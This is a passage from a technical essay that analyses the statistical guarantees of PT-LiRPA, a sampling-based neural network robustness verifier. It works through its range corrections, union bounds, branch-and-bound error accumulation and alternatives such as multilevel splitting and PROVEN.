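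Marzari and colleagues consider estimating the output range directly by sampling, but they argue for keeping the relaxation because a sampled minimum of f is almost always too high. In the toy example, the lowest sampled output is −32.82, while the true minimum is −33. An extreme-value correction brings the lower end down to −34.02, but the upper end, 18.83, is still just below the true maximum. The linear bounds from sampled ranges, −34.4 and 24.23, enclose the whole true range. The relaxation is conservative, and its slack can outweigh the small errors that sampling introduces. This argument requires enough slack, and it concerns validity on the entire region, which the coverage guarantee does not address.

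The paper calls the guarantee in Theorem 3.4 weak but cites two advantages of the theorem: it has a closed formula for the number of samples needed for any desired confidence and coverage, and it requires little computation. Sampling the network's output also has both advantages.

### High coverage without robustness

The relaxation sometimes has no slack. At ε = 0.342 the toy network is not quite robust, because f falls to −0.022 at the corner (0.342, 0.658) and is negative on about 1.4 millionths of the square. If CROWN's area rule sets the slopes, the backward pass with exact ranges gives a lower bound of exactly −0.022, which is the minimum of f.

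If the exact range of y₁, whose upper end is 2.156, is replaced with a sampled one, the method declares the network robust whenever the sampled maximum falls short by more than about 0.013, because the lower bound on f then becomes positive. The inputs that bring y₁ within that distance of its true maximum fill only about 3.4 millionths of the square. The bound therefore comes out positive in about 97% of runs with 10,000 samples and about 30% of runs with 350,000. The coverage guarantee still holds, because f is positive on more than 99.999% of the square, but a positive bound does not prove that the network is robust.

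The gap between coverage and robustness widens sharply with the number of inputs. Take 784 inputs, as many as the pixels in a standard image of a handwritten digit, let each vary between −1 and 1, and define

f(x) = 0.5 − mean(x).

This function is negative whenever the average input exceeds 0.5, and it reaches −0.5 at the corner where all inputs equal 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average differs from its expected value, the failing part occupies at most e⁻⁹⁸ of the region's volume, which is less than 10⁻⁴². Among 350,000 random inputs, the lowest value of f would typically be about 0.4. Sampling the output would therefore certify 99.999% coverage with 99% confidence, and the claim would be true even though f is negative around that corner.

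Other methods find this failure easily. Since f is linear, interval propagation gives its exact minimum of −0.5. A gradient-based attack would raise every input and reach the same corner. The full verifier of Marzari and colleagues runs such an attack before it computes any bounds, so it would catch this example too. But the coverage guarantee does not depend on that step and would be the same without it.

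The same effect can make the sampled ranges inside a network too narrow. Consider f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(mean(x) − 0.5) on the same region. The neuron's true input range is [−1.5, 0.5], but the samples would span roughly [−0.6, −0.4]. PT-LiRPA would then treat the neuron as always off and compute a lower bound of 0.25, while the true minimum is −0.25.

Interval propagation gives exact ranges for the first layer, so a verifier has no reason to sample there. The pseudocode still samples every intermediate layer, including the first. In deeper layers, exact ranges are generally impractical to compute, and there too a neuron may take its extreme values only near a corner that the samples never approach.

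Tolerance limits also don't bound how far a neuron may go beyond its sampled range. In the last example, the neuron exceeds its sampled maximum by about 0.9, more than four times the width of the sampled range, on a part of the region too small to affect R. Marzari and colleagues point out this limitation of Wilks's result and widen the ranges with extreme-value theory to address it.

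## Extending the guarantee to the whole region

To cover every point of the region, a method must bound how far a neuron's true minimum can lie below the smallest sampled value. This requires an assumption about the values between samples. Marzari and colleagues consider two such assumptions. The first limits how fast the neuron's value can change with the input. The second, which their verifier relies on, describes how rare low values become near the minimum. The rest of this section mostly discusses minima, but the same arguments apply to maxima with the signs reversed.

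### A bound from the rate of change

A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if its values at two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Every ReLU network has such a constant. If a sample falls within a distance Δ/L of the input where the neuron is smallest, the sampled minimum is at most Δ too high. All n samples miss this ball with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nμ), where μ is the share of the region that the ball covers. Theorem 3.5 uses the ball's volume for μ and states that the error is at most Δ with probability at least

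1 − exp(−n(Δ/L)^d · π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where d is the number of inputs and the last factor is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

The formula omits two corrections. It does not divide the ball's volume by the region's volume, (2ε)^d, so it gives the correct share only for a region of volume 1. It also ignores that the ball may extend beyond the region. If the minimum is at a corner, only a fraction 2^(−d) of the ball lies inside. The journal version of the paper describes and illustrates this truncation, which the preprint does not mention, but the formula is the same in both. With both corrections, a ball of radius r ≤ 2ε around a corner covers a share (r/4ε)^d times the volume of the unit ball. For such balls, the printed formula is therefore conservative when ε is below 1/4 and can be far too optimistic when ε is larger.

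The toy network with ε = 2 is a counterexample to the printed formula. Its neuron z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ reaches its minimum of −5 at the corner (−2, −1), and L = √5. With 10,000 samples, the formula gives a probability of at least 99.996% that the sampled minimum is within 0.04 of −5. But the inputs for which z₁ is within 0.04 of −5 form a triangle of area 0.0004 in a square of area 16, so the true probability is 22%.

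Even the corrected formula is not useful for images. In 784 dimensions, the unit ball has a volume of about 10⁻⁶⁵³, so it would take roughly 10¹¹²⁵ random inputs to get one within a distance ε of a given corner. The closest of 350,000 random inputs is typically about 30ε from that corner. For a first-layer neuron with 784 equal weights w, L is 28w, so the Lipschitz argument allows an error of about 840wε. This is more than the entire 784wε difference between the neuron's value at the centre and its minimum, which interval propagation finds without any sampling. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may become too loose when there are many inputs or L is large.

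### An interval from the two lowest samples

The second approach comes from de Haan's *Estimation of the Minimum of a Function Using Order Statistics* (1981). According to a review of a later paper, *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points*, he studied uniform sampling of a function with a single minimum point. The assumption is that, close to the minimum l*, the share of the region on which the function lies within y of l* is about c·y^α. The exponent α is called the tail index, and when it is high, values near the minimum are very rare.

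To derive the interval, let Y₁ and Y₂ be the lowest and second-lowest sampled values, at distances D₁ and D₂ above l*.

1. The shares of the region with values below Y₁ and Y₂ are cD₁^α and cD₂^α.
2. These shares are the two lowest of n uniform random points between 0 and 1. Given the second-lowest, the lowest is equally likely to be anywhere below it, so the ratio (D₁/D₂)^α is uniform between 0 and 1. The unknown c cancels.
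3. With probability 1 − p, this ratio is at most 1 − p, which means that D₁ ≤ (1 − p)^(1/α)·D₂.
4. Since D₂ = D₁ + (Y₂ − Y₁), solving for D₁ gives the bound

l* ≥ Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁)/((1 − p)^(−1/α) − 1).

For small p, the correction is about α/p times the gap between the two lowest samples. It has to be this large because these two samples can fall close together by chance even when both are far from the minimum. The multiplier must allow for all but a fraction p of such cases.

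The tail index α depends on the geometry near the minimum. A linear neuron on a box reaches its minimum at a corner. The points where its output is within y of that minimum form a small pyramid whose volume grows like y^d, where d is the number of inputs with nonzero weight, so α = d. A smooth function that has its minimum in the interior and curves upward in every direction has α = d/2.

*Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics* (2011) gives guidance on deriving such intervals from random search. In *Estimating the end-point of a probability distribution using minimum-distance methods*, Hall and Wang (1999) propose an estimator for cases where only a few extreme values are available.

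### The exponent in the published formula

In Theorem 3.7, Marzari and colleagues widen both ends of each sampled range with this kind of correction. But they print the exponent as −a rather than −1/α, with

a ≈ log ν / log((Y_ν − Y₃)/(Y₃ − Y₂)).

Here ν is n^ξ rounded down, and the experiments use ξ = 0.85. The quantity a estimates α. Under the tail assumption, the distance between the ν-th lowest sample and the minimum grows like ν^(1/α), so the logarithm in the denominator grows like (log ν)/α, and the quotient approaches α. The paper also defines a as the power in the limiting distribution 1 − exp(−x^a), and that power is the tail index.

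The exponent should therefore be −1/a. The preprint and the journal article, including the journal's pseudocode, print it as −a. It is unclear whether the experiments used the printed formula, because the project's repository, *ProbVerNet*, did not yet contain the PT-LiRPA code in November 2025.

The two versions agree only when α = 1. With the printed exponent, the true confidence for one end of a range is (1 − p)^(α²) instead of 1 − p. The table shows the effect for p = 0.01, assuming α is known exactly.

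| Tail index α | Correction in gaps, exponent −1/α | Correction in gaps, exponent −α | True confidence with −α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 99% |
| 2 | 198 | 49 | 96% |
| 5 | 497 | 19 | 78% |
| 16 | 1,591 | 5.7 | 8% |
| 100 | 9,950 | 0.6 | below 10⁻⁴³ |

In the printed formula, the correction shrinks as α rises, even though a higher α means the samples are likely to be further from the minimum relative to the gap between them.

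### What the interval assumes

Even with the right exponent, the interval rests on a limit theorem, so its confidence approaches 1 − p only as the number of samples grows, provided that the lowest samples are close enough to the minimum for the power law to hold. Theorem 3.7 nevertheless states its guarantee for any fixed n. It also uses an estimate of the tail index where the derivation requires the true value, without accounting for the estimation error.

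The estimate should come from the extreme tail, so the theory requires ν/n to approach zero as n grows. With 350,000 samples and ξ = 0.85, ν is about 51,600, or 15% of the sample. Marzari and colleagues chose ξ using what they call the mean error of the estimated ranges, which falls as ξ rises and then levels off. But this "error" is the size of the correction, not the distance to the true minimum. A low value means that the ranges are narrow but doesn't show that they are wide enough.

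They pay more attention to smoothness. They write that the limit law holds for uniformly differentiable functions, which include networks with sigmoid or tanh activations but not ReLU networks. For ReLU networks, they propose splitting each unstable neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case, so that the network is linear on each piece. To sample a piece, they draw from the whole region and discard the inputs that fall outside that piece.

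They report that they typically discard under 5% of samples, and they attribute this to violations of the constraints becoming rarer as the sample grows. This reasoning is wrong, since the expected share of discarded inputs depends only on the volume of the piece. The two pieces of a split together fill the region, so if sampling one discards 5%, sampling the other discards 95%. A full split would produce up to 2ᵏ pieces for k unstable neurons. The pseudocode computes its first set of ranges before it has split anything.

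The lack of smoothness is a minor problem. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces, so close to a unique minimum the volume of low values grows exactly like y^d, even if several pieces meet there. If the minimum extends over a flat set of dimension k, the power is d − k. The tail assumption therefore holds for ReLU networks without any splitting, but only close to the minimum, and how close depends on the input dimension. For a linear neuron with 784 equal weights, the power law is exact on only 1/784! of the region's volume, or about 10⁻¹⁹³⁰, so no realistic sample would include a point from that part.

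### Dividing the error among thousands of neurons

Adding the error probability p for both ends of all m ranges gives 2mp, so the overall confidence is 1 − 2mp. This argument, called a union bound, does not require errors for different neurons to be independent, as Marzari and colleagues note. If the verifier also splits the region, the sum would have to include the ranges of every subproblem.

Under the union bound, an overall confidence of 99% for 2,048 neurons requires p to be at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The correction is nearly proportional to 1/p, so it becomes about 4,100 times as large as at p = 0.01. For the benchmark network with 45,000 neurons, p must be about 10⁻⁷.

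The paper is inconsistent about which p the experiments used. When measuring the correction on digit classifiers, it sets p = 0.01, "thus ensuring a confidence level of at least 99% in the final results". But with p = 0.01, 1 − 2mp is negative for any network of more than 50 neurons, so the union bound guarantees nothing. For the certified radii, the paper instead states 1 − 2mp ≥ 0.99.

Marzari and colleagues' own measurements make the second figure hard to believe. On a digit network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, they varied p and found that their output bounds were tighter than those of the deterministic method α-CROWN when p was at least 0.005, and looser when it was smaller. The union bound requires a p about 2,000 times smaller than 0.005. On the same network, the average correction at p = 0.01 was 8.78% of the sampled minimum. At the required p, it would be about 360 times the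 sampled minimum, and with ranges that wide the method could not have improved on CROWN's certified radius by the reported 60%. The experiments therefore probably used a p close to 0.01 for each end of each range.

The true confidence could still be higher than the union bound guarantees, because the errors of different neurons may coincide, but that would need its own proof. If the errors were independent and each of the 4,096 ends had 99% confidence, the probability that all of them are correct would be only about 10⁻¹⁸.

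Much of the cost comes from basing the correction on a single gap. The derivation works just as well with the k-th lowest sample in place of the second. The ratio of the lowest share to the k-th lowest exceeds w with probability (1 − w)^(k−1), which gives

l* ≥ Y₁ − (Y_k − Y₁)/(w^(−1/α) − 1), with w = 1 − p^(1/(k−1)).

For z₁ in the toy network, where α is 2 and the true range is 12 wide, the typical corrections with 10,000 samples are as follows.

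| Error allowed per end | Two lowest samples | Lowest and tenth-lowest |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01 | 7.0 | 0.31 |
| p = 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 29,000 | 1.2 |

With ten samples, the correction grows only fourfold when p shrinks by a factor of 4,100. So in low dimensions, a union bound over thousands of neurons is practical if the method uses more of the tail and the tail index is known.

### Why uniform samples stay near the centre

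Using more order statistics does not help when the samples never get near the extremes. For example, a first-layer neuron that averages inputs between −1 and 1 has a range of exactly [−1, 1], but it reaches the ends only when all inputs are −1 or all are 1. In a random input, high and low values mostly cancel, so the average stays close to zero. The next table shows the share of the true range that 350,000 uniform samples typically span, for the numbers of inputs in the paper's example and experiments.

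| Inputs | Where this number occurs | Share of the true range sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The toy network | 99.8% |
| 5 | Aircraft collision avoidance | 92% |
| 16 | Photographs under simulated lighting changes | 63% |
| 784 | Handwritten digits | 9.5% |
| 3,072 | Small colour photographs | 4.8% |
| 9,408 | The larger photographs of the 2022 competition | 2.7% |

Taking more samples helps little. With 784 inputs, 10,000 samples span 7.9% of the range and a billion span 12.5%. These figures assume equal weights, which is close to the worst case, but if the weights follow a normal distribution, 350,000 samples still span only about 12%. Samples span much more of the range when a neuron depends on only a few inputs. Neurons in deeper layers behave like this first-layer neuron when few earlier neurons change state within the region, because they are then almost linear in the input.

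Such ranges also appear stable long before they are correct. On the lighting benchmark, Marzari and colleagues increased the sample size until the ranges changed by less than 0.001 on average, and took this as evidence that 350,000 samples were enough. For the averaging neuron with 784 inputs, going from 300,000 to 350,000 samples also moves each end of the range by less than 0.001, but the samples still miss about 90% of the true range.

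The extreme-value correction cannot detect the missing part. Near the edge of what the samples reach, the values of this neuron are distributed almost like a bell curve, and standard approximations for the extremes of a bell curve show what the method would do:

- The estimated tail index comes out at about 3, although the true one is 784.
- With the printed exponent and p = 0.01, a typical correction moves the end of the range from about 0.095 to 0.23. It reaches the true value of 1 in under 1% of runs.
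- With the exponent −1/a, a typical correction is about ten times as large, and it covers the true end in roughly half of the runs. The stated confidence is 99%.
- With the true index of 784 and the exponent −1/α, the correction is more than 300 times the distance from the centre of the range to its end, so the range is correct but useless.

This can lead to a false certificate even in a network with a single hidden neuron, where the union bound barely reduces the confidence. An example is f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(mean(x) − 0.5), the earlier example of uncorrected ranges failing. The method still declares this network robust unless the correction raises the upper end of the neuron's range from about −0.4 to above zero. For p = 0.01, Theorem 3.7 gives 98% confidence in the range. By the same approximations, the method would issue the false certificate in roughly nine runs out of ten with the printed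 exponent, and in about three out of ten with −1/a.

The verifier's gradient-based attack would not catch this error. It starts from the centre or a random point and follows the gradient of f, but the gradient is zero wherever the neuron is off, so the attack never moves. CROWN, with the exact range from interval propagation, gives a lower bound of −0.25, which is the true minimum.

### Whether slack can replace a correct range

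Marzari and colleagues apply the correction to their toy network, again with 10,000 samples.

| Value | Exact | Corrected range |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [−5, 7] | [−5.02, 6.99] |
| z₂ | [−10, 18] | [−10.00, 18.10] |
| y₁ | [−36, 22] | [−36.21, 22.28] |
| y₂ | [0, 20] | [0, 19.92] |
| f | [−33, 18.86] | [−34.02, 18.83] |

Like the output range, the ranges of z₁ and y₂ miss their true maxima, and the paper does not mention this. So in its example of the whole-region guarantee, the ranges of two of the four hidden neurons do not cover the whole region.

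The paper does not state p for this example. If each end failed with probability 1%, the probability of three or more failures among the nine ends that sampling could miss would be at most 3%, however the errors depend on each other. The corrections are also far below what 99% confidence requires, with either exponent, unless the gaps between the two most extreme samples happened to be tiny in this run. The corrections for z₁ are 0.06 and 0.02, while the average gap would be about 0.035. For a tail index of 2, a correction of one gap gives a confidence of only 25%.

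Even so, the slack in the relaxation makes up for these errors. With the corrected ranges, the backward pass gives final bounds of −34.91 and 24.3, which enclose the true output range. Marzari and colleagues found the same on a real network, where they used a mixed-integer program to compute the exact ranges of all ten outputs for one digit image. The bounds from sampled ranges enclosed every exact range and were tighter than the α-CROWN bounds.

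The bounds are often correct because the last step of the backward pass minimizes a linear function over the entire box, including the corners that no sample approaches. The missing parts of the neuron ranges therefore affect the result only through neurons that switch on or off outside their sampled ranges. If few neurons do so, or if their effect on the output is small, the ordinary slack in the bounds can absorb the error.

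However, the confidence of 1 − 2mp covers only the ranges, and the proof does not use slack. If a range is wrong, the proof no longer applies, and the paper does not give the probability that slack will make up for the error. The network with one hidden neuron has no slack, because its relaxation is exact when the ranges are exact. Tighter ranges are also meant to remove slack, so the method has the least protection when its bounds are closest to the true minimum.

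### Searching for extremes

Before PT-LiRPA, the 2018 robustness score CLEVER used extreme value theory to estimate a network's local Lipschitz constant from samples, as Marzari and colleagues note. Dividing the margin at an input by this constant gives an estimate of how large a perturbation the network can withstand. In the same year, Ian Goodfellow objected that the score can be far too high under gradient masking, where a network's output is almost flat around most inputs but changes sharply elsewhere. The network with one hidden neuron is an extreme case. Its gradient is zero at every sampled input, so the estimated constant is zero and the estimated safe distance is unlimited.

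One remedy is to move the samples toward the extremes. Thomas Lew and Marco Pavone proposed adversarially guided sampling for computing the reachable sets of dynamical systems. The method moves each random input by gradient steps that push the output outward. For a single neuron, these steps raise or lower its value before activation. For the averaging neuron with 784 inputs, a single large step that changes every input by the sign of its gradient reaches the corner where the value is exactly at its maximum.

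This would fix the false certificate above, because the search would follow the neuron's own input rather than the flat output f. The coverage guarantee still holds if a method keeps its uniform samples and uses the new points only to widen the ranges. The formulas for Y₁ and Y₂ assume independent uniform draws, so they do not apply to points that a search has moved. The widened ranges are still inner estimates, because gradient steps may stop at a local maximum or stall where earlier neurons are off.

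Multilevel splitting reaches rare events by another route. Marzari and colleagues cite work by Webb and colleagues from 2018, who use this Monte Carlo method to estimate the probability that a network violates a property. The method divides one very rare event into a chain of moderately rare ones:

1. Draw a set of random inputs and find the threshold that the highest tenth of their values exceed.
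2. Discard the rest, copy the survivors, and move each copy by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
3. Repeat with the new set until the threshold reaches the level of interest, and multiply the shares that survived at each stage.

In the example with one hidden neuron, the neuron switches on in about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the region. Uniform sampling would in practice never find this part, but splitting would need about 141 stages if one in ten samples survived each stage. The thresholds must track a quantity that rises gradually toward the event, such as the neuron's input. The output f would not work, because it has the same value at all the starting points.

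Splitting estimates how much of the region has neuron values beyond a threshold, not the neuron's maximum. If the random steps never enter a small, isolated area where the neuron's value is even higher, the estimate will miss that area, and a range built from the highest value found can still be too narrow.

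## Branch and bound with sampled ranges

When one pass of linear bounds cannot decide a problem, most verifiers split it into smaller problems and bound each separately. Branch and bound repeats this until the bounds decide every piece or time runs out. Wang and Tsiotras explain that the pieces typically allow tighter relaxations than the original problem, and that the process gives a sound and complete answer after finitely many splits. That guarantee requires valid bounds on every piece. With sampled ranges, each new piece adds another chance of error, which the confidence stated for PT-LiRPA does not account for.

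### Splitting the region or splitting a neuron

The toy network at ε = 0.3 is robust, with a minimum of 1.7, but the backward pass with interval ranges gives a lower bound of only −1.93. Splitting the square of inputs can close this gap. If we cut it at x₁ = 0, interval propagation shows that y₁ is never positive on the left half, and the lower bound on f there rises to 3.9, which proves that half robust. The right half still has a negative bound, −1.5, but cutting it at x₂ = 1 gives two quarters with bounds of 0.1 and 3.9. The three proven pieces cover the whole square, so the network is proven robust.

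The other way is to fix the sign of an unstable neuron, here y₁. If y₁ ≤ 0, its ReLU outputs zero and f equals x₁ + 6x₂, which is at least 3.9 on the square. If y₁ ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs y₁ and f equals −27x₁ + 14x₂, which is at least 1.7. One split completes the proof, and the second bound is the exact minimum.

Splitting the input region works best when there are few inputs. For a 784-pixel image, halving the range of every pixel once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. When the splits are on neurons instead, the number of unstable neurons limits the number of pieces.

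### The verifier line by line

Marzari and colleagues present their verifier as Algorithm 1 in the preprint. The journal version renumbers it as Algorithm 3 and writes out the attack steps, which the preprint describes only in the text. It runs as follows:

1. Lines 3–4 run a gradient-based attack on the whole region. If the attack finds an input with f ≤ 0, the verifier returns "not robust".
2. Line 5 draws n random inputs and computes a sampled range for each neuron, widened by the extreme-value correction.
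3. Lines 6–7 use these ranges to compute a lower and an upper bound on f, and put the region on a list of undecided pieces.
4. Lines 8–9 start a loop that runs until the list is empty. Each round splits the listed pieces into a batch of t smaller ones.
5. Lines 10–12 draw fresh samples in each new piece, then compute new ranges and new bounds on f.
6. Lines 13–14 return "not robust" if any piece has a negative upper bound or if an attack inside a piece succeeds.
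7. Line 15 discards every piece with a positive lower bound and keeps the rest for the next round.
8. Line 16 returns "robust" once the list is empty.

The pseudocode never tests the bounds from line 6, so it splits even a region that those bounds already prove safe. Line 15 replaces the whole list with what is left of the current batch, so a piece that did not fit into the batch would be discarded without being proved safe. The actual program, which builds on α,β-CROWN, presumably keeps such pieces. The pseudocode also has no time limit, so it never returns "unknown".

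### How errors add up

When the list is empty, Marzari and colleagues conclude that the network is robust on the whole region with confidence at least 1 − 2mp. But 2mp is the union bound for one set of ranges, and each piece has its own set. If the ranges of all K discarded pieces must be correct, the union bound guarantees a confidence of only 1 − 2mpK.

This sum overstates the risk of a false "robust". Suppose the network violates the property at some input x*. At each level of splitting, x* lies in only one piece, unless it falls on a shared border. The verifier can return "robust" only if it discards a piece that contains x*, which requires an error in that piece's ranges. Errors in other pieces don't matter. With D levels of splitting, the probability of a false "robust" is therefore at most 2mpD.

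The table shows how small p must be for 99% overall confidence with 300 neurons, the size of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

| Ranges that the union bound counts | Largest p allowed |
|---|---|
| One set | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One set at each of 10 levels | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| All sets for 1,000 pieces | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Halving every piece at each level produces about a thousand pieces after ten levels. If most splits leave one half proven and the other undecided, reaching a thousand pieces can take hundreds of levels.

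The stated confidence can fail even where the range correction works as intended. Take a single input x between 0 and 1 and the network

f(x) = c − ReLU(x − 0.99),

with c just below 0.01, so that f is negative only in a tiny interval next to x = 1. The neuron's tail index is 1, for which the printed exponent and the correct one agree. With p = 0.01, the upper end of the neuron's range is therefore too low in about 1% of cases. When this happens in the piece that contains x = 1, the lower bound on f becomes positive and the verifier discards the violation.

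An attack that starts from the centre of each piece doesn't prevent this at first, because the gradient is zero wherever the neuron is off. Repeated halving gives the pieces [0.5, 1], [0.75, 1] and so on. The sixth, [0.984, 1], is the first whose centre is above 0.99, from where the attack can reach x = 1. By then the verifier has had five chances to discard the violation, and it returns a false "robust" in nearly 5% of runs. The formula 1 − 2mp implies a rate of at most 2%.

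A similar problem affects the search for the largest ε that the method can certify. For ten images on the digit network with 2,048 neurons, Marzari and colleagues computed ranges 253 times, or about 25 times per image. Each time the search tests a radius that is too large, there is another chance of certifying it wrongly. A union bound over 25 computations would lower the permitted p from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻⁷.

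### An error budget for an unknown number of pieces

The verifier cannot divide the permitted error by K or D at the start, because both depend on how tight the bounds turn out to be. A smaller p also widens the ranges and loosens the bounds, which leads to more splits, and the number of pieces can become very large. The same group had earlier used branch and bound with sampled ranges to map all inputs that have a given property. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025), their later paper with Manuele Bicego, reports that the single tree in that method often breaks the result into many fragments and can, in the worst case, exhaust the computer's memory.

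A budget that shrinks with depth would restore the guarantee, provided that the range corrections are themselves reliable. For an overall error of 1%, level d could receive

0.01/(d(d + 1)).

These shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the 1% total, so their sum never exceeds 1%, however many levels the verifier needs. With 300 neurons, p at level 10 would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. A correction that uses only the two most extreme samples would have to be 110 times as large, relative to the gap between them, as for a single set of ranges at 99% confidence. If it uses the most extreme and the tenth most extreme sample, and the tail index is known to be 5, the factor is less than two.

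One could make every bound in the tree valid at once by applying the same formula to the pieces in the order they arise. The thousandth piece would then need a p of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. With either budget, the verifier must draw new samples after it has fixed the piece. If it reused the parent's samples, the choice of piece could depend on them, and the error probability for a fixed piece would no longer apply. The pseudocode draws new samples for each piece.

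Marzari and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. In the preprint, the output line of the pseudocode gives the confidence 1 − 2mp for both answers. The journal version drops it from that line, but the text still gives it for "robust".

Other verification work handles the pieces differently. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) estimates a perception system's error separately for different regions and applies a union bound over them. In its autonomous-racing experiment, the bounds covered more than the targeted 95% of test cases, and the paper names the union bound as a likely cause. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) decides each piece with CROWN's sound bounds, so adding pieces adds no statistical error.

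### Sampling after a neuron split

Splitting the input region produces smaller boxes, which the verifier can sample directly. Splitting on a neuron produces less regular pieces, which Marzari and colleagues sample by rejection, keeping only the draws that give the neuron the chosen sign. The accepted inputs are still independent and uniform over the piece.

Repeated splitting may leave few sampled inputs in each piece. Splitting neurons s levels deep divides the region into up to 2ˢ pieces. If all 2ˢ pieces are the same size, 350,000 draws leave about 342 inputs per piece after ten levels and about one after 18. The pieces usually differ in size, so some run out of samples much sooner.

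The extreme-value correction has little justification with few samples, because it relies on a limit theorem for large samples. At ξ = 0.85, the published formula for the lower end is undefined with five or fewer samples, because ν is then at most 3 and the formula requires a sample above the third-lowest. The paper doesn't explain what the verifier does in such cases.

The verifier could keep drawing until it has enough inputs, but for a piece that fills a millionth of the region, 350,000 accepted inputs would take about 350 billion draws. Treating a piece without samples as empty would be unsafe, because it can still contain violations. In the earlier example, the network is f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(mean(x) − 0.5), with 784 inputs between −1 and 1. If the correction widens the neuron's range above zero, the verifier can split the neuron into an "off" and an "on" case. The "on" case contains every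 violation, but it fills only about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the region, so no sample will fall in it.

A better solution is to use deterministic ranges wherever samples are scarce, which adds no statistical error. In this example, the "on" case needs no range for the neuron, because f equals 0.75 − mean(x) there and has a minimum of −0.25.

Splitting neurons also can't correct a range that wrongly shows a neuron as stable. The verifier splits only neurons it considers unstable, so if the samples suggest that a neuron is always off, the verifier never creates the "on" case. Smaller input regions or new samples may still reveal the mistake, but only if the verifier keeps splitting that part of the region.

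### Which answers an outsider can check

A counterexample found by an attack is still easy to check, and its validity does not depend on the confidence level or the sampled ranges.

The verifier can also return "not robust" because a piece has a negative upper bound. In that case the pseudocode doesn't return an input, so an outsider can't check the result by running the network on one. But a negative upper bound means that f should be negative everywhere in the piece, and the verifier already has samples from it. If all neurons share these samples, as in the pseudocode, the linear bounds are valid at each sample, and widening the ranges normally doesn't change that. Every sample is then a real counterexample, and the verifier could return any of them.

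If each neuron had its own samples, as the proof of the coverage guarantee assumes, a negative upper bound could be wrong, and an error in any piece could produce a false "not robust". The union bound would therefore have to count every piece the verifier examines. The verifier could avoid this by running the network on one input from the piece with the negative upper bound. If f is negative at that input, "not robust" is correct; otherwise, the upper bound is false.

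A "robust" answer comes with no comparable evidence. An outsider can refute it by finding a counterexample, but a failed search does not confirm it. Repeating the procedure with new samples may not help, because uniform samples in high dimensions miss the same corners every time. A stronger check would be to save the discarded pieces and bound each one with a deterministic method. If all the bounds are positive, the result is an ordinary proof. However, the procedure may have discarded a piece only because its sampled ranges were too narrow, and a deterministic method may need many more splits to decide that piece.

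This difference matters for the published results because PT-LiRPA answered "safe" on all eight image instances that it decided and α,β-CROWN left open. Readers comparing outputs could also misread the labels, because the description of the project's code repository, *ProbVerNet*, uses "SAT" for a robust network and "UNSAT" for one that is not robust, the reverse of the competition's convention and of the paper's own results table.

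## Bounding the probability of a violation

A linear bound computed from a sampled neuron range can be false. Other methods keep every bound sound and treat the input as random. They bound the probability that an input from a stated distribution violates the property.

### A linear bound with a random input

PROVEN, the method of Weng and colleagues, starts with an ordinary backward pass, which gives a linear function g·x + c that never exceeds f in the region. A deterministic verifier would now minimize this function. PROVEN instead calculates how often it is positive when the input X is random. Whenever g·X + c is positive, f(X) is positive too, so

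P(f(X) > 0) ≥ P(g·X + c > 0).

The right-hand side involves only a weighted sum of random numbers. With few inputs, its distribution is easy to compute exactly. With many, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. Let μ be the value of the linear function at the centre x₀, and ‖g‖² the sum of its squared coefficients. If the noise is independent between coordinates, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε, and if μ is positive, then

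P(f(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖g‖²)).

The toy network at ε = 0.4 shows how much each step loses. It is not robust there, because f falls to −2.4 at the corner (0.4, 0.6), but a uniformly drawn input violates the property with probability only 1/84, or 1.2%. CROWN's backward pass, with neuron ranges that also come from backward passes, gives f ≥ −5.62x₁ + 7.89x₂ − 5.29. At the centre this equals 2.60, and ‖g‖² is 93.8. Three figures for the probability that the property holds follow:

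- Hoeffding's inequality gives at least 20%.
- The exact distribution of the linear function gives at least 86.1%.
- The true value is 98.8%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a weak bound here because there are only two inputs. To certify 99.99%, it requires μ to be at least 4.29ε‖g‖. The worst-case analysis requires μ to exceed ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is at most √d·ε‖g‖ for d inputs. The inequality therefore cannot improve on the worst case at this level with 18 inputs or fewer. With 784 inputs whose coefficients all equal w, the worst-case noise lowers the sum by 784εw, while random noise lowers it by less than about 120εw with probability 99.99%. The permitted noise could then be 6.5 times as large if the linear function stayed the same.

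The linear function changes with ε, because a larger ε widens the neuron ranges and loosens the relaxation. On ReLU networks, Weng and colleagues report radii at 99.99% probability that are 10.6% to 78.9% larger than CROWN's. For a digit network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the radius rises from 0.02397 to 0.03524 at 99.99%, but only to 0.03601 if a probability of 5% is enough. Beyond that radius, the linear bound is close to zero even at the centre, so lowering the required probability hardly increases it. According to the description of these experiments, the noise was limited to CROWN's radius, where no violation is possible. The reported radii are informative only if the noise grew with them, as the inequality assumes.

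Gaussian noise is harder to handle because it has no upper limit, so it can fall outside the region where the linear bound holds. Weng and colleagues require 99.7% of the noise to lie inside, and cite the rule that a normal variable stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time. A standard deviation of ε/3 meets this requirement for one pixel. But with 784 independent pixels, all of them stay within ε in only about 12% of noisy images, and a valid certificate would have to subtract the other 88% from the probability it guarantees. To keep 99.99% of images inside, the standard deviation would have to be about ε/5.3.

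For a distribution that stays inside the region, PROVEN guarantees that the margin over one chosen rival class is positive with at least the computed probability.

### Splitting on neuron signs

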